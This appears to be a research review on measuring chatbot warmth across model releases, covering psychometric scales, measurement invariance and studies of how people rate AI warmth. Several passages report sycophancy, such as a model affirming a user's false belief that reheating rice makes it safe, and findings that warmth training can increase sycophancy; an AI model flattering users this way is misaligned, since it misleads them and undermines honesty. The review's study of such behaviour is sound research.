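# Measuring drift toward warmth in chatbot personas across model releases

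## What is warmth in a chatbot, and what would count as drift?

Warmth is the impression that someone means well. Together with competence, the impression that someone can carry out their intentions, it makes up most of what people conclude about one another. People form similar impressions of chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, which use a large language model to answer in ordinary language. The companies that run these chatbots regularly update or replace the model, which can change the chatbot's abilities and also its persona (the manner and apparent character it shows when no one has asked it to play a role). Psychologists have long measured warmth in people, and their scales might also show whether a persona grows warmer from one release to the next.

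In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to eat cooked rice left on the counter overnight. One reply reads: "No. Bacteria in rice at room temperature can produce a toxin that survives reheating. Discard it." Another reads: "Oh no, I'm sorry about your rice! Please don't risk it, though. Bacteria in rice at room temperature can produce a toxin that survives reheating, so I'd throw it out." The replies give the same facts and advice but differ in manner. Most readers would probably find the second warmer, and they have little reason to think either more competent.

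### Two judgements that an observer makes

The pairing of warmth and competence comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology about how people see individuals and groups. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick explain the pairing in terms of survival. Someone who meets a stranger has to work out whether the stranger intends good or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on that intention. Warmth covers traits that bear on intent, such as friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality, while competence covers traits that bear on ability, such as intelligence, skill and creativity. In one line of research they review, the two dimensions account for 82% of the variation in how people perceive everyday social behaviour. Many researchers divide warmth into sociability (friendliness) and morality (honesty and fairness).

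Most of this research concerned people meeting in person. But *Artificial Impressions* (2025) notes that researchers who study how listeners judge speakers by their language use similar dimensions, so it is reasonable to apply the model to text.

Both dimensions are judgements made by an observer. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a language model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. This definition can be used without deciding whether the model feels anything. The same reply can be warmer to one audience than to another, so a warmth score always applies to a text and a particular set of readers together.

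Judgements of warmth and competence also affect each other. When people judge an individual, the two tend to rise together modestly, which psychologists call the halo effect. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found a similar effect with a chatbot. They instructed one model, Gemini 2.0, to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 participants talked with it and rated it on a seven-point scale. Going from minimal to maximal warmth in the instructions raised warmth ratings by 2.83 points, and going from minimal to maximal competence raised them by 0.86 points. So a release that gives better answers could seem warmer even if its manner hasn't changed. But the whole 0.86-point gain came from the step between minimal and medium competence, so the effect may be small among assistants that are already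 capable.

### Traits that resemble warmth

Four other traits often accompany warmth, and a poorly designed measure could detect any of them instead. The replies to the rice question below, all invented, illustrate the differences.

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling. A reply can show cognitive empathy and still be hardly friendly, as in "You hate wasting food and you're hoping to hear that it's fine. It isn't. Throw it out." Readers associate affective empathy much more closely with warmth. With a second group of 57 participants, Kadambi and colleagues varied the two kinds of empathy in the chatbot's instructions. Going from minimal to maximal affective empathy raised warmth ratings by 1.31 points, while the same change in cognitive empathy raised them by 0.32.

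A polite reply can be cold, as in "It may be advisable to consider discarding the rice, should that not prove inconvenient." Linguists distinguish positive politeness, which uses compliments and expressions of interest to affirm the listener, from negative politeness, which uses hedges and indirect wording to avoid imposing. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) found in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* that language models rely on negative politeness even where people would build rapport. They warn that users may find such wording cold or insincere although its content is appropriate. A measure of warmth that counted hedges and courtesies would therefore score some cold replies as warm.

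Human-like tone means sounding like a particular person rather than a manual. A reply such as "Ugh, did that last week and was sick for two days. Bin it" sounds very human but expresses no particular goodwill. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduced automated scores for human-like tone and for several social impressions, including warmth. In text from language models, human-like tone correlated at 0.87 with social closeness but only at 0.45 with warmth, so the scores for tone and warmth share about a fifth of their variation.

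Sycophancy is the trait most easily confused with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues define it narrowly as affirming what a user believes, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the user in the opening example had added, "I think reheating makes it safe." The reply "Correct. Reheating makes it safe" would be sycophantic and false, but not warm. The warm reply from that example would contradict the user in a friendly way.

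In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied stance (what the model says) and demeanor (how it says it) independently across four chatbots, and 224 people each discussed driverless cars with one of them. When the chatbot was complimentary, it seemed less authentic if it shifted toward the user's opinion than if it kept a balanced view (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). When it was neutral, it seemed more authentic if it shifted (4.09 against 3.71). The effect of stance therefore depended on demeanor, which would be unlikely if the two were one trait.

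A sycophantic chatbot can still seem warmer to people when warmth and sycophancy are defined separately. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) placed more moral trust in a sycophantic model, meaning that they believed more strongly in its integrity, which is part of the morality facet of warmth. Agreeing with people may therefore raise warmth ratings even when the wording stays plain, so a researcher who sees warmth rise should check whether agreement rose too.

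### How training could make an assistant warmer

A language model first learns from very large amounts of text, and developers then train it further to be useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes one stage of that further training, preference tuning, as largely about the style of language and about preferences that are hard to put into numbers. In its classic form it goes like this:

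1. The model writes two replies to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these choices.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It gives every reply a score.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The second step rests on a simple formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

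P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

If people who compare the two rice replies choose the warm one 73 times in 100, the reward model learns to score it about one point higher. Training then makes the features that raised the score more common, perhaps even in answers unrelated to food. The assistant can therefore become warmer without anyone asking for it. If people mostly chose the cool reply, training would make the assistant cooler. The evidence on whether people prefer warm or cool replies is mixed. Developers can also train for manner directly, as Ibrahim and colleagues did when they fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten in a warmer style.

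### What counts as a version, and what counts as drift

A version is one identifiable state of a model. It may be a named release or a dated update, which is easy to miss because it keeps the old name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version distinguished prime from composite numbers with 84% accuracy, while the June version scored 51% on the same questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a single model name that OpenAI can point to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

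Warmth drift is a lasting change in warmth between versions under the same conditions of use. "Lasting" excludes differences that vanish when someone repeats the test. Chatbots vary from one run to the next even when nothing about them has changed, and small details of a test can add to the variation. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The likeliest cause was that the order of the questions had changed between days.

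"Under the same conditions of use" excludes more, because at least three things besides the model can make an assistant seem warmer.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Kadambi and colleagues produced the 2.83-point difference entirely by changing these instructions, using the same model throughout. That is a very large difference on a seven-point scale, and an operator could make a similar change in an afternoon.

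User settings and memory can also affect how warm a chatbot seems. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews research in which people who felt that a chatbot had adapted to them also tended to find it warm. An assistant that has stored a year of someone's conversations may therefore seem friendlier than it used to, even if its model hasn't changed.

Then there is the mix of questions. In the warmth and competence part of the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, participants who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.37 on average, and those who discussed biology or history rated it at 3.80. Take those figures at face value and suppose that the share of personal questions in a sample rises from 30% to 60%. Average warmth goes up by about 0.17 points, and the model has not changed at all. (The gap was smaller in the empathy part of the experiment, and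 there it could have been chance.)

A user who finds the assistant friendlier after a new system prompt is right that the product has changed. But it would be wrong to attribute that change to the new model, and someone who sees only the public app often can't tell whether the prompt or the model caused it.

### What has to hold before a release is "warmer"

Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the thing it is named after.

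*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test a measure of sycophancy, a related trait, for reliability and validity. Answers to its eight questions were consistent with one another, which is evidence of reliability. They scored 0.86 in one sample and 0.83 in the next on a standard index of internal consistency that has a maximum of 1. To test validity, the team asked people to rate chatbots that other researchers had instructed to be either flattering or challenging. The flattering ones averaged 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging ones 2.70. The scores also had almost no relation to how much raters trusted the chatbot, so the scale does not simply measure approval.

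A measure can be reliable without being valid. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a standard metric classed 84.5% of a model's responses as polite, while only 41.7% counted as correct for the culture in question. The metric might return the same score every time and still not measure what people in that culture consider polite.

Suppose, then, that readers rate a new release half a point warmer than the old one on a seven-point scale. Before anyone can report that the new release is warmer, several separate claims have to be true:

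1. The scale measures warmth when the subject is a chatbot, and does not mainly measure politeness, agreement or general liking.
2. Half a point is more than the difference that appears when the old release goes through the same test twice.
3. Readers use the scale in the same way for both releases, a condition called measurement invariance. If people have come to expect friendliness from chatbots, a reply that earned a 5 last year may earn a 4 now.
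4. Both releases answered the same questions with the same system prompt and the same settings.
5. The difference shows up again with fresh questions and on a later date.

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. For instance, a thousand raters make an average very precise, but adding raters does not correct the imbalance if the new release happened to get more questions about relationships. A further claim is that preference tuning caused the difference. Comparing two finished releases cannot settle this, because developers usually change many things between releases.

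## How do psychologists measure warmth and competence, and how good are their scales?

Psychologists usually measure warmth by asking people to rate how well each adjective on a short list fits a person or group, called the target, and then averaging the ratings. This takes participants a minute or two. It is much harder to show that the average reflects warmth and means the same thing for two different targets, and researchers have often skipped this step.

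### The items

The best-known scale dates from 2002, when Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues published *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. Participants rated 23 groups in American society, such as elderly people, rich people and housewives. Each question took the form "As viewed by society, how ... are members of this group?", with an adjective in the gap. The researchers asked about society's view because people may be reluctant to admit their own prejudices, so the answers record what people think others think. In a footnote, the researchers warn against confusing the warmth people attribute to a group with the warmth they feel toward it. For example, someone can consider a colleague well-meaning and still not enjoy his company.

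Abele, Hauke and colleagues divided each dimension into two facets in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (2016). They had 1,808 people in six countries rate themselves on five-point scales between opposites such as "very friendly" and "very unfriendly". They began with 28 items and kept the 20 that worked best, five for each facet.

Rating ten targets on 20 items each soon tires people out, so Koch, Smith and colleagues (2024) used only two items for each of four facets in *Validating a brief measure of four facets of social evaluation*. Participants either answered a question that began "to what extent do you think of", followed by the target and an adjective, or estimated what most Americans think.

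| Scale | Warmth items | Competence items | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiske and colleagues | tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere | competent, confident, independent, competitive, intelligent | 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) |
| Abele and colleagues, from the pool of 28 | Sociability: affectionate, caring, empathetic, friendly, helpful, warm. Morality: considerate, fair, honest, just, reliable, trustworthy | Ability: capable, clever, competent, efficient, intelligent, persistent. Assertiveness: ten items, including ambitious and self-confident | Five steps between two opposites |
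| Koch and colleagues | Sociability: warm, friendly. Morality: honest, sincere | Ability: capable, skilled. Assertiveness: confident, determined | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |

Names for the facets vary. Abele and colleagues use "warmth" for what the table lists as sociability, and Koch and colleagues use "friendliness". All three scales also count some form of confidence toward competence, so a speaker who hedges more may score lower on competence without knowing any less.

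### How researchers test a scale

The usual first check is internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to the different items agree. The most common index is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, with k items whose answers correlate at r on average,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.80, and six such items give 0.86. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The four warmth items of Fiske and colleagues had an alpha of 0.82 among both students and other adults, and the facet scales of Abele and colleagues had alphas between 0.70 and 0.75.

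A scale can have a high alpha even when its items measure more than one trait. Suppose a scale has three items about friendliness and three about honesty. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.8, and items on different subjects correlate at 0.3. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.5, which gives the six-item scale an alpha of 0.86.

Confirmatory factor analysis can detect this problem. The researcher states in advance which items reflect which underlying trait, or factor. Software then estimates each item's loading, the strength of its connection to that factor, and calculates the correlations the answers should show. If "friendly" has a loading of 0.8 on warmth and "sincere" has 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If "capable" has a loading of 0.7 on competence, and warmth and competence correlate at 0.4, then "friendly" and "capable" should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7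 × 0.4 ≈ 0.22.

Fit indices summarise how far the observed correlations differ from the predicted ones. Two common indices are the CFI, which by convention should be at least 0.95, and the RMSEA, which by convention should be no higher than about 0.06. Some researchers use looser cut-offs.

In 2002, Fiske and colleagues used an exploratory analysis, in which software sorts questions into factors by how their answers correlate, without testing a prediction. They ran it separately for each of the 23 groups, and it typically produced five to eight factors from 26 questions. They built their scales from the questions that repeatedly fell into the same factor.

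Researchers also check how a scale's scores relate to other scores. A scale has convergent validity if it correlates well with measures of the same trait or a closely related one, and discriminant validity if it correlates more weakly with measures of different traits. Abele and colleagues found that sociability correlated at 0.56 with morality, but only at 0.29 with ability and 0.17 with assertiveness, as their model predicts.

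Koch and colleagues found the same pattern, with one exception. When people gave their own opinions of social groups, ability correlated slightly more strongly with friendliness and morality than with assertiveness, the other component of competence. The halo effect probably explains some of this.

### What must be equal before two averages are comparable

Even a scale that passes all these tests can give a misleading comparison between two targets. The reason lies in the model that factor analysis uses for each item:

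rating = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The trait is how warm the rater considers the target. The loading is how many points the rating rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the rating the item would get if the trait were zero, so it reflects how readily people apply that word to that target. Error is everything else that affects the rating, such as a slip of the mouse.

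Measurement invariance comes in levels, and each level adds a requirement to the one before:

1. **Configural invariance:** the same items reflect the same factors for every target.
2. **Metric invariance:** each item also has the same loading for every target. Researchers can then compare correlations, for instance whether warmth goes with trust equally strongly for doctors and for politicians.
3. **Scalar invariance:** each item also has the same intercept for every target. Only now can researchers compare averages.

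Some researchers add a strict level, which requires the amount of error to be equal too. They also accept partial invariance, where a few items don't meet the equality requirement but at least two per factor meet it for every target.

An invented example shows why the intercept matters. People read a letter from a neighbour and one from a bank, then rate both senders on four items. They consider the two equally well-meaning, so the trait is 4 for each. Every loading is 0.8, and every intercept is 1 except the bank's intercept for "warm", which is 0 because people hesitate to call any bank warm, however well it treats them.

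| Item | Neighbour | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 | 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 |
| Warm | 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 | 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Honest | 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 | 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 |
| Sincere | 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 | 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 |
| Average | 4.20 | 3.95 |

The bank scores a quarter of a point lower even though people think equally well of both senders. A shifted intercept can also hide a real difference. If people thought the bank slightly better intentioned than the neighbour, with a trait level of 4.3, its average score would be 4.19 and the two would look the same.

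Unequal loadings distort comparisons of change. If the bank's loadings were 0.4 and the neighbour's 0.8, the same improvement in people's opinion would raise the neighbour's score twice as much as the bank's.

### How the published scales performed

For years, few researchers ran these tests on warmth and competence scales. In *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022) found only nine published studies that reported a confirmatory factor analysis. So they asked other researchers for their data and ran the tests themselves, first on English-language studies and then on German ones. For every target, they checked whether the items formed one warmth factor and one competence factor. They then tested the highest level of invariance each dataset reached across the targets that passed.

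| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 78 | 29 |
| Publications | 43 | 23 |
| Participants | 20,819 | 10,854 |
| Targets tested | 586 | 507 |
| Targets with the expected two factors | 204 (34.8%) | 178 (35.1%) |
| Targets with at least partial scalar invariance | 67 (11.4%) | 58 (11.4%) |

The English scales had good internal consistency, averaging 0.84 for warmth and 0.83 for competence on an index similar to alpha. But the expected structure appeared for only about a third of the targets, and only about one target in nine met the condition for comparing averages, which was the purpose of most of the original studies. Every target from the original publication reached full scalar invariance in just three of the 78 English datasets.

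Much of the loss came at the first step, where targets dropped out if their items did not form two clean factors. Of the 189 English targets that went on to the invariance tests, 67 (again about a third) reached at least partial scalar invariance.

These figures call for some caution because the cut-offs for acceptable fit were a choice, and Friehs and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too strict about small departures from equality. Newer methods are more lenient, but they do not know how much using them would have changed the results. A failed test also doesn't show the size or direction of the bias. Some of the published differences between groups are probably real and too large for the bias to explain fully.

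Small samples and missing data look like weaker explanations. Small samples can make a factor analysis break down, and 134 of the English models gave no usable estimates. But only 10 of the German models had that problem, and the German success rate was the same. The team obtained data for only 36% of the eligible English studies, which might have skewed the selection, but it obtained data for 72% of the German studies and found nearly identical results.

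Friehs and colleagues could not explain why so many comparisons failed. They suggest that some targets may be harder to judge on warmth and competence than others, and their data included unusual ones such as companies, animals and geometrical shapes. They also trace part of the problem to the original scales. Later researchers freely added and removed adjectives, often without giving a reason, so the warmth scale is now a set of loosely related lists. They recommend using more than three items per dimension and larger samples, and routinely reporting invariance tests.

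### Warmth and competence in eight countries

Warmth scales work better than competence scales when people in different countries rate the same target. In *Comparing Social Perceptions of Culturally Emic Protagonists Using the Stereotype Content Model* (2023), Schemmerling, Friehs and colleagues analysed ratings from 2,901 people, mostly students, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, Spain, Argentina, Portugal and Brazil. Participants rated their head of state, physicians, and the movement protesting against COVID measures. The six warmth items were good-natured, cooperative, likable, honest, trustworthy and well-intended. The six competence items were capable, competent, efficient, influential, assertive and persistent.

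Across all eight countries, warmth ratings reached at least partial metric invariance for all three targets. Warmth ratings of heads of state and the protest movement also reached partial scalar invariance, so their averages were comparable across countries, but ratings of physicians did not. Competence ratings failed at the configural level for heads of state and physicians. Across all the combinations of countries the team tried, 25 of 57 competence analyses failed at that level.

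The team concludes that warmth is largely universal and competence more specific to a culture, a somewhat stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. Before testing, the team ranked the items in each country by loading and matched them by rank, so the strongest warmth word in Brazil could be paired with a different word in Germany. The results suggest that each country has a similar idea of warmth, but they don't show that "honest" or "likable" works the same way everywhere.

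Warmth failed at the configural level for two of the three targets even when the team compared only Portugal and Brazil, which share a language. The words that dropped out of the competence scale were mainly about assertiveness, so part of the problem with competence may come from mixing ability and assertiveness in one score. Schemmerling and colleagues leave open whether the cause was technical or a real difference between cultures.

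### One warmth score or two?

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth measuring sociability and morality separately.

The best evidence for splitting warmth and competence into facets comes from Koch and colleagues, who ran five studies with 7,972 people in total. In one study, participants rated themselves, a close friend, an acquaintance and a celebrity. A model with four facets fitted well, with a CFI of 0.98 or 0.99 depending on the wording and layout of the questions. A model with only warmth and competence reached 0.92 or 0.93, below the usual cut-off. The gap was much smaller for ratings of 20 social groups, where the four-facet model reached 0.99 and the two-dimension model 0.96 to 0.98. Splitting warmth seems to matter more when people judge individuals than when they judge groups.

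The facets also predicted different choices. Koch and colleagues had people play hypothetical games for money. In one game, players decided whether to take advice from someone who might profit by deceiving them, and that person's reputation for morality best predicted whether they took it. In another, players could let someone report a dice roll on their behalf, which would pay off if that person lied for them. Friendliness best predicted that choice. Abele and colleagues had earlier found that self-rated morality helped predict self-esteem across their whole sample after accounting for the other facets, but self-rated sociability did not.

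On the other side, Schemmerling and colleagues cite work by Bick and others (2022), who found that facets within a dimension correlate so highly that they are hard to tell apart. The numbers from Abele and colleagues give this some support. Their four-facet model fitted only a little better than their two-dimension model (0.95 against 0.93). The correlation of 0.56 between sociability and morality also understates how closely the two go together, because random error in both scores weakens any correlation between them. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

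0.56 / √(0.75 × 0.70) = 0.77.

That is a strong relationship, though well short of 1. The two positions are also closer than they look. Koch and colleagues found that a model in which the facets belong to two broader dimensions fits about as well as their preferred one, so a researcher can report both the facets and an overall score.

There is good reason to score the facets of warmth separately when tracking a persona over time, even if they usually move together. Suppose an assistant's friendliness score rises from 4.5 to 5.1 while its morality score falls from 5.0 to 4.4, because readers have begun to find it insincere. A single warmth score that averaged the two would stay at 4.75 and show no change. People answer the same questions whether the facets are scored separately or together.

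### A scale made for robots

Roboticists have their own scale, which may seem the natural choice for a chatbot. Carpinella and colleagues developed it over four studies in *The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS)* (2017). They drew on the stereotype content model and on Godspeed, an earlier set of questionnaires from Bartneck, Croft and Kulic's *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots* (2009). Critics had found that Godspeed's dimensions correlated highly with one another and that its structure did not hold up in new data.

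The scale has 18 items. Participants read "how closely are the words below associated with the category robots?" and answer from 1 (definitely not associated) to 9 (definitely associated).

- **Warmth:** happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional.
- **Competence:** capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent, knowledgeable.
- **Discomfort:** scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful, aggressive.

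Discomfort, which was not part of the stereotype content model, emerged from the factor analyses. Carpinella and colleagues showed that it does not simply reflect unfamiliarity with robots. Adding it is useful because a machine might seem both kind and unsettling, and a scale with only warmth and competence would not measure how unsettling it seems.

Later tests gave mixed results. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2017), in *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction*, had people hand objects to a robot, and confirmed that each set of six items was consistent and measured a single attribute. Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary validation of the European Portuguese version of the Robotic Social Attributes Scale*, translated the scale and gave it to 185 young adults. The original structure did not fit until they removed seven items, including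 "social" and "organic". When 85 of the participants answered again after 15 weekdays, reliability ranged from poor to acceptable. The two studies differed in language and in whether people had a robot in front of them, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

A more basic problem is that the warmth items may not fit Carpinella and colleagues' definition of warmth, which is whether another being intends to help or harm. According to an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on humans and robots, expert reviewers judged that the final items do not capture the attributes as the developers defined them. "Compassionate" clearly concerns intent, but "organic", "feeling" and "emotional" have more to do with whether the robot seems alive. An assistant that began to sound more like a person could therefore score higher on warmth without seeming any kinder.

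### The best starting point, and what "validated" covers

The eight items of Koch and colleagues are the best place to start because their warmth words describe goodwill, each facet has its own score, and the scale has worked both for people's own impressions and for their estimates of society's view. The 2002 scale mixes the facets and asks about society's view. The facet scales of Abele and colleagues have richer content, but the evidence for them comes from people describing themselves. Other researchers have since reworded such items to describe someone else. For example, *Unemployment, Employability and COVID19* reports alphas of 0.92 for morality and 0.96 for sociability. Those values show that the answers agree with one another, but they don't establish the scale's structure.

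The eight-item scale needs more items. Partial invariance requires at least two items per factor that behave identically for every target, and each facet here has exactly two. If one word, such as "sincere", changes meaning between targets, the morality facet no longer qualifies. Adding one or two items to each facet would give some protection. "Caring" for sociability and "fair" and "trustworthy" for morality are good candidates from Abele and colleagues' item pool. "Helpful" and "reliable" are worse because people also use them to describe a product that works well. The longer version would need its own testing, because the published results apply only to the original eight items.

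The same limit applies to any scale described as "validated", because the evidence covers only the items, raters and targets that were tested. Koch and colleagues tested theirs in English on residents of the United States, and they decline to generalise beyond that country. A translation needs new evidence, and so does a new kind of target such as a chatbot. Koch and colleagues' tests of fit and prediction also don't establish whether the intercepts are equal for any two targets, so anyone comparing averages, including those of two chatbot releases, has to check that in their own data.

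Model fit can worsen even when the targets are human. Koch and colleagues also had people rate strangers from Facebook profile pictures. The four-facet model still fit better than the two-dimension model, but its CFI fell to 0.94 and its RMSEA rose to 0.12, twice the usual limit. Someone who rates a single reply from an unfamiliar chatbot has similarly little information.

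## Do the scales still work when the subject is a chatbot?

People readily rate machines on warmth, and their ratings change when a machine's manner changes, so existing scales can distinguish a very friendly chatbot from a very cold one. They may not be able to detect a small difference between two releases. Some words on the scales mean something different when applied to a chatbot, and the main studies measured warmth with only one or two items, too few to check for this. Some researchers give the questionnaire to the model instead of to human raters, but the model's descriptions of itself may have little to do with how warm people find its replies.

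### Do people think about machines in these terms?

A warmth rating makes sense only if the target could have good or bad intentions, and a simple tool such as a kettle has none. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) therefore began the nine studies in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* by testing whether people see AI systems as more than tools. The studies had 3,300 participants, all living in the United States, and covered systems such as Siri, Netflix's recommendations and the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

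In each of the first three studies, 30 people judged AI systems and ordinary tools with similar uses. They attributed more intentions and goals to the AI systems and thought it more appropriate to thank them. The differences were modest. Whether the target was an AI system or a tool explained 11% of the variation in attributed intentions, and people expected to feel no more grateful to one than to the other.

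McKee and colleagues then asked 99 people to write a few sentences about each of 14 AI systems. The instructions didn't mention warmth or competence. A dictionary program sorted the words by topic, and on average 9.4% of the content concerned warmth and 10.7% concerned competence. Another 113 people wrote about AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition, and the figures were 8.5% for warmth and 11.5% for competence. The program counts both "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" as warmth content, so these percentages show how much people thought about warmth, not how warm they found the systems.

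Those studies did not cover chatbots like ChatGPT, and McKee and colleagues recommend including language models in later research. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in large language models*. They asked 207 Chinese speakers with experience using language models to describe the models in at least three words, translated the 612 answers into English and sorted them with the same dictionary. Competence accounted for 38% of the words and warmth for 13%. Within warmth, morality accounted for 11% and sociability for 3%, so people seldom brought up friendliness on their own.

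The exact shares depend on the dictionary, which its developers built for descriptions of people. Some of its word lists are hundreds of times longer than others, and longer lists match more words. But competence came up more often than warmth in all three sets of descriptions, and the gap was widest for language models. People asked to rate a chatbot's warmth may therefore form an opinion on the spot.

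### Do the ratings follow what the machine does?

Scores on a useful scale have to change with the machine's behaviour. In their remaining studies, McKee and colleagues had participants use a five-point scale to rate warmth on two items, "warm" and "well-intentioned", and competence on two more, "competent" and "intelligent".

In the first of these studies, 154 people estimated how most Americans see 15 systems. Virtual assistants averaged 3.11 for warmth, and game-playing systems averaged 2.66. Their competence scores were almost the same, at 3.68 and 3.65, so participants did not simply rate one kind of system higher on everything.

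The two warmth items did not agree very well. Their reliability was 0.63, against 0.81 for the competence items. With two items, a reliability of 0.63 means the answers correlate at only about 0.46. People may consider a recommendation system well-intentioned without finding it warm.

Reliability was similar (0.65 and 0.66) when about 1,800 people read short descriptions of a fictional AI called Rho. Some read that its designers rewarded it for helping people, and others read that they rewarded it for pursuing other goals, such as beating opponents at games. Participants thought the helpful version shared human interests slightly more (3.31 against 3.15). The helpful description raised warmth ratings by only about 0.09 points through that belief.

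The effect was much larger when people dealt with an AI directly. In the last study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game against one of three AI players. Each side received ten tokens per round and chose how many to give away, and every token given became five for the other side. Each player finished the round with 50 tokens if both gave everything, and with ten if neither gave anything. But a player who kept everything while the other gave everything finished with 60, so each side had to consider the other's intentions.

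Participants read how their AI player had learned to value their winnings. Before seeing its first move, they rated the most generous type 3.08 for warmth on average and the most selfish type 2.26. The type of player explained 9% of the variation in warmth ratings at that point and 31% after two rounds. The warmth items also agreed with each other better in this study, with a reliability of 0.80, perhaps because people answer more consistently when they have seen the machine act. If so, ratings of replies that people have just read should be more dependable than ratings of chatbots in general.

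The ratings also predicted behaviour. People who rated the AI as warmer gave it more tokens in both rounds, while competence ratings were clearly related to giving only in the second round.

Participants rated the generous and selfish players differently before either had made a visible move, because of what they had read. A news story about a company's motives could likewise change a chatbot's warmth ratings even if its replies stayed the same. Raters comparing releases should therefore not know which company or release a reply comes from.

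### Changing a chatbot's warmth on purpose

Kadambi and colleagues tested an actual chatbot, and their experiment shows most directly how well people separate warmth from competence. Across its two parts, 115 people had more than 2,000 exchanges with the chatbot. The 58 people in the warmth and competence part had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations of minimal, medium and maximal warmth and competence, and then answered one question per trait, such as "How warm was the AI?"

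The table shows how much the average rating rose, on a seven-point scale, when the instructions went from minimal to maximal.

| Rating | More warmth in the instructions | More competence in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2.83 | 0.86 |
| Competence | 0.40 | 2.97 |
| Human-likeness | 1.31 | No clear change |
| Sharing the user's feelings | 1.68 | 0.45 |
| Understanding the user's perspective | 1.33 | 1.02 |
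| Trust | 0.60 | 2.31 |
| Usefulness | 0.53 | 3.02 |

The warmth rating rose about three times as much with the warmth instructions as with the competence instructions, and the competence rating rose about seven times as much with the competence instructions as with the warmth instructions. This is good evidence of discriminant validity, because people did not simply rate the chatbot they preferred higher on both scales.

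The experiment is less informative about small differences. Each participant encountered all nine versions, which makes contrasts easy to notice, and a chatbot instructed to be minimally warm is probably colder than any assistant a company would release. The participants were also unlike most chatbot users, since they were students in Los Angeles with an average age of 21.

The 2.83-point difference had a standard error (margin of uncertainty) of 0.14 points, so an experiment of the same size could probably have distinguished a true difference of half a point from chance. But with a single question, the researchers could not check what participants meant by "warm". Some may have meant friendly, and others that the chatbot seemed to share their feelings.

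### Words that change sides

A scale made for people can fail on chatbots if a word that measures one dimension in people measures the other in chatbots. To look for such words, Wu and colleagues had a second sample of 219 people rate how well 49 words applied to language models, then ran an exploratory factor analysis. The words came from the earlier free descriptions and a Chinese personality questionnaire.

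They reported two factors, which they called competence and warmth. The competence factor included expected words such as "intelligent", "knowledgeable" and "efficient". It also included "patient" (loading 0.78) and "trustworthy" (0.54), which usually suggest warmth when people describe one another.

Wu and colleagues suspect that people see a chatbot's patience as a product of its programming. This seems plausible, since a person who calmly explains something for the tenth time is making an effort for someone else, while users expect this of software.

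The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues supports the result for trust. Their instructions to the chatbot listed trustworthiness as part of warmth, but trust rose by 2.31 points when the instructions asked for more competence and by only 0.60 when they asked for more warmth. People seem to trust a chatbot mainly when it gets things right. Adding "trustworthy" to the morality facet, which the evidence from human targets seemed to support, would therefore bring competence into the warmth score for chatbots.

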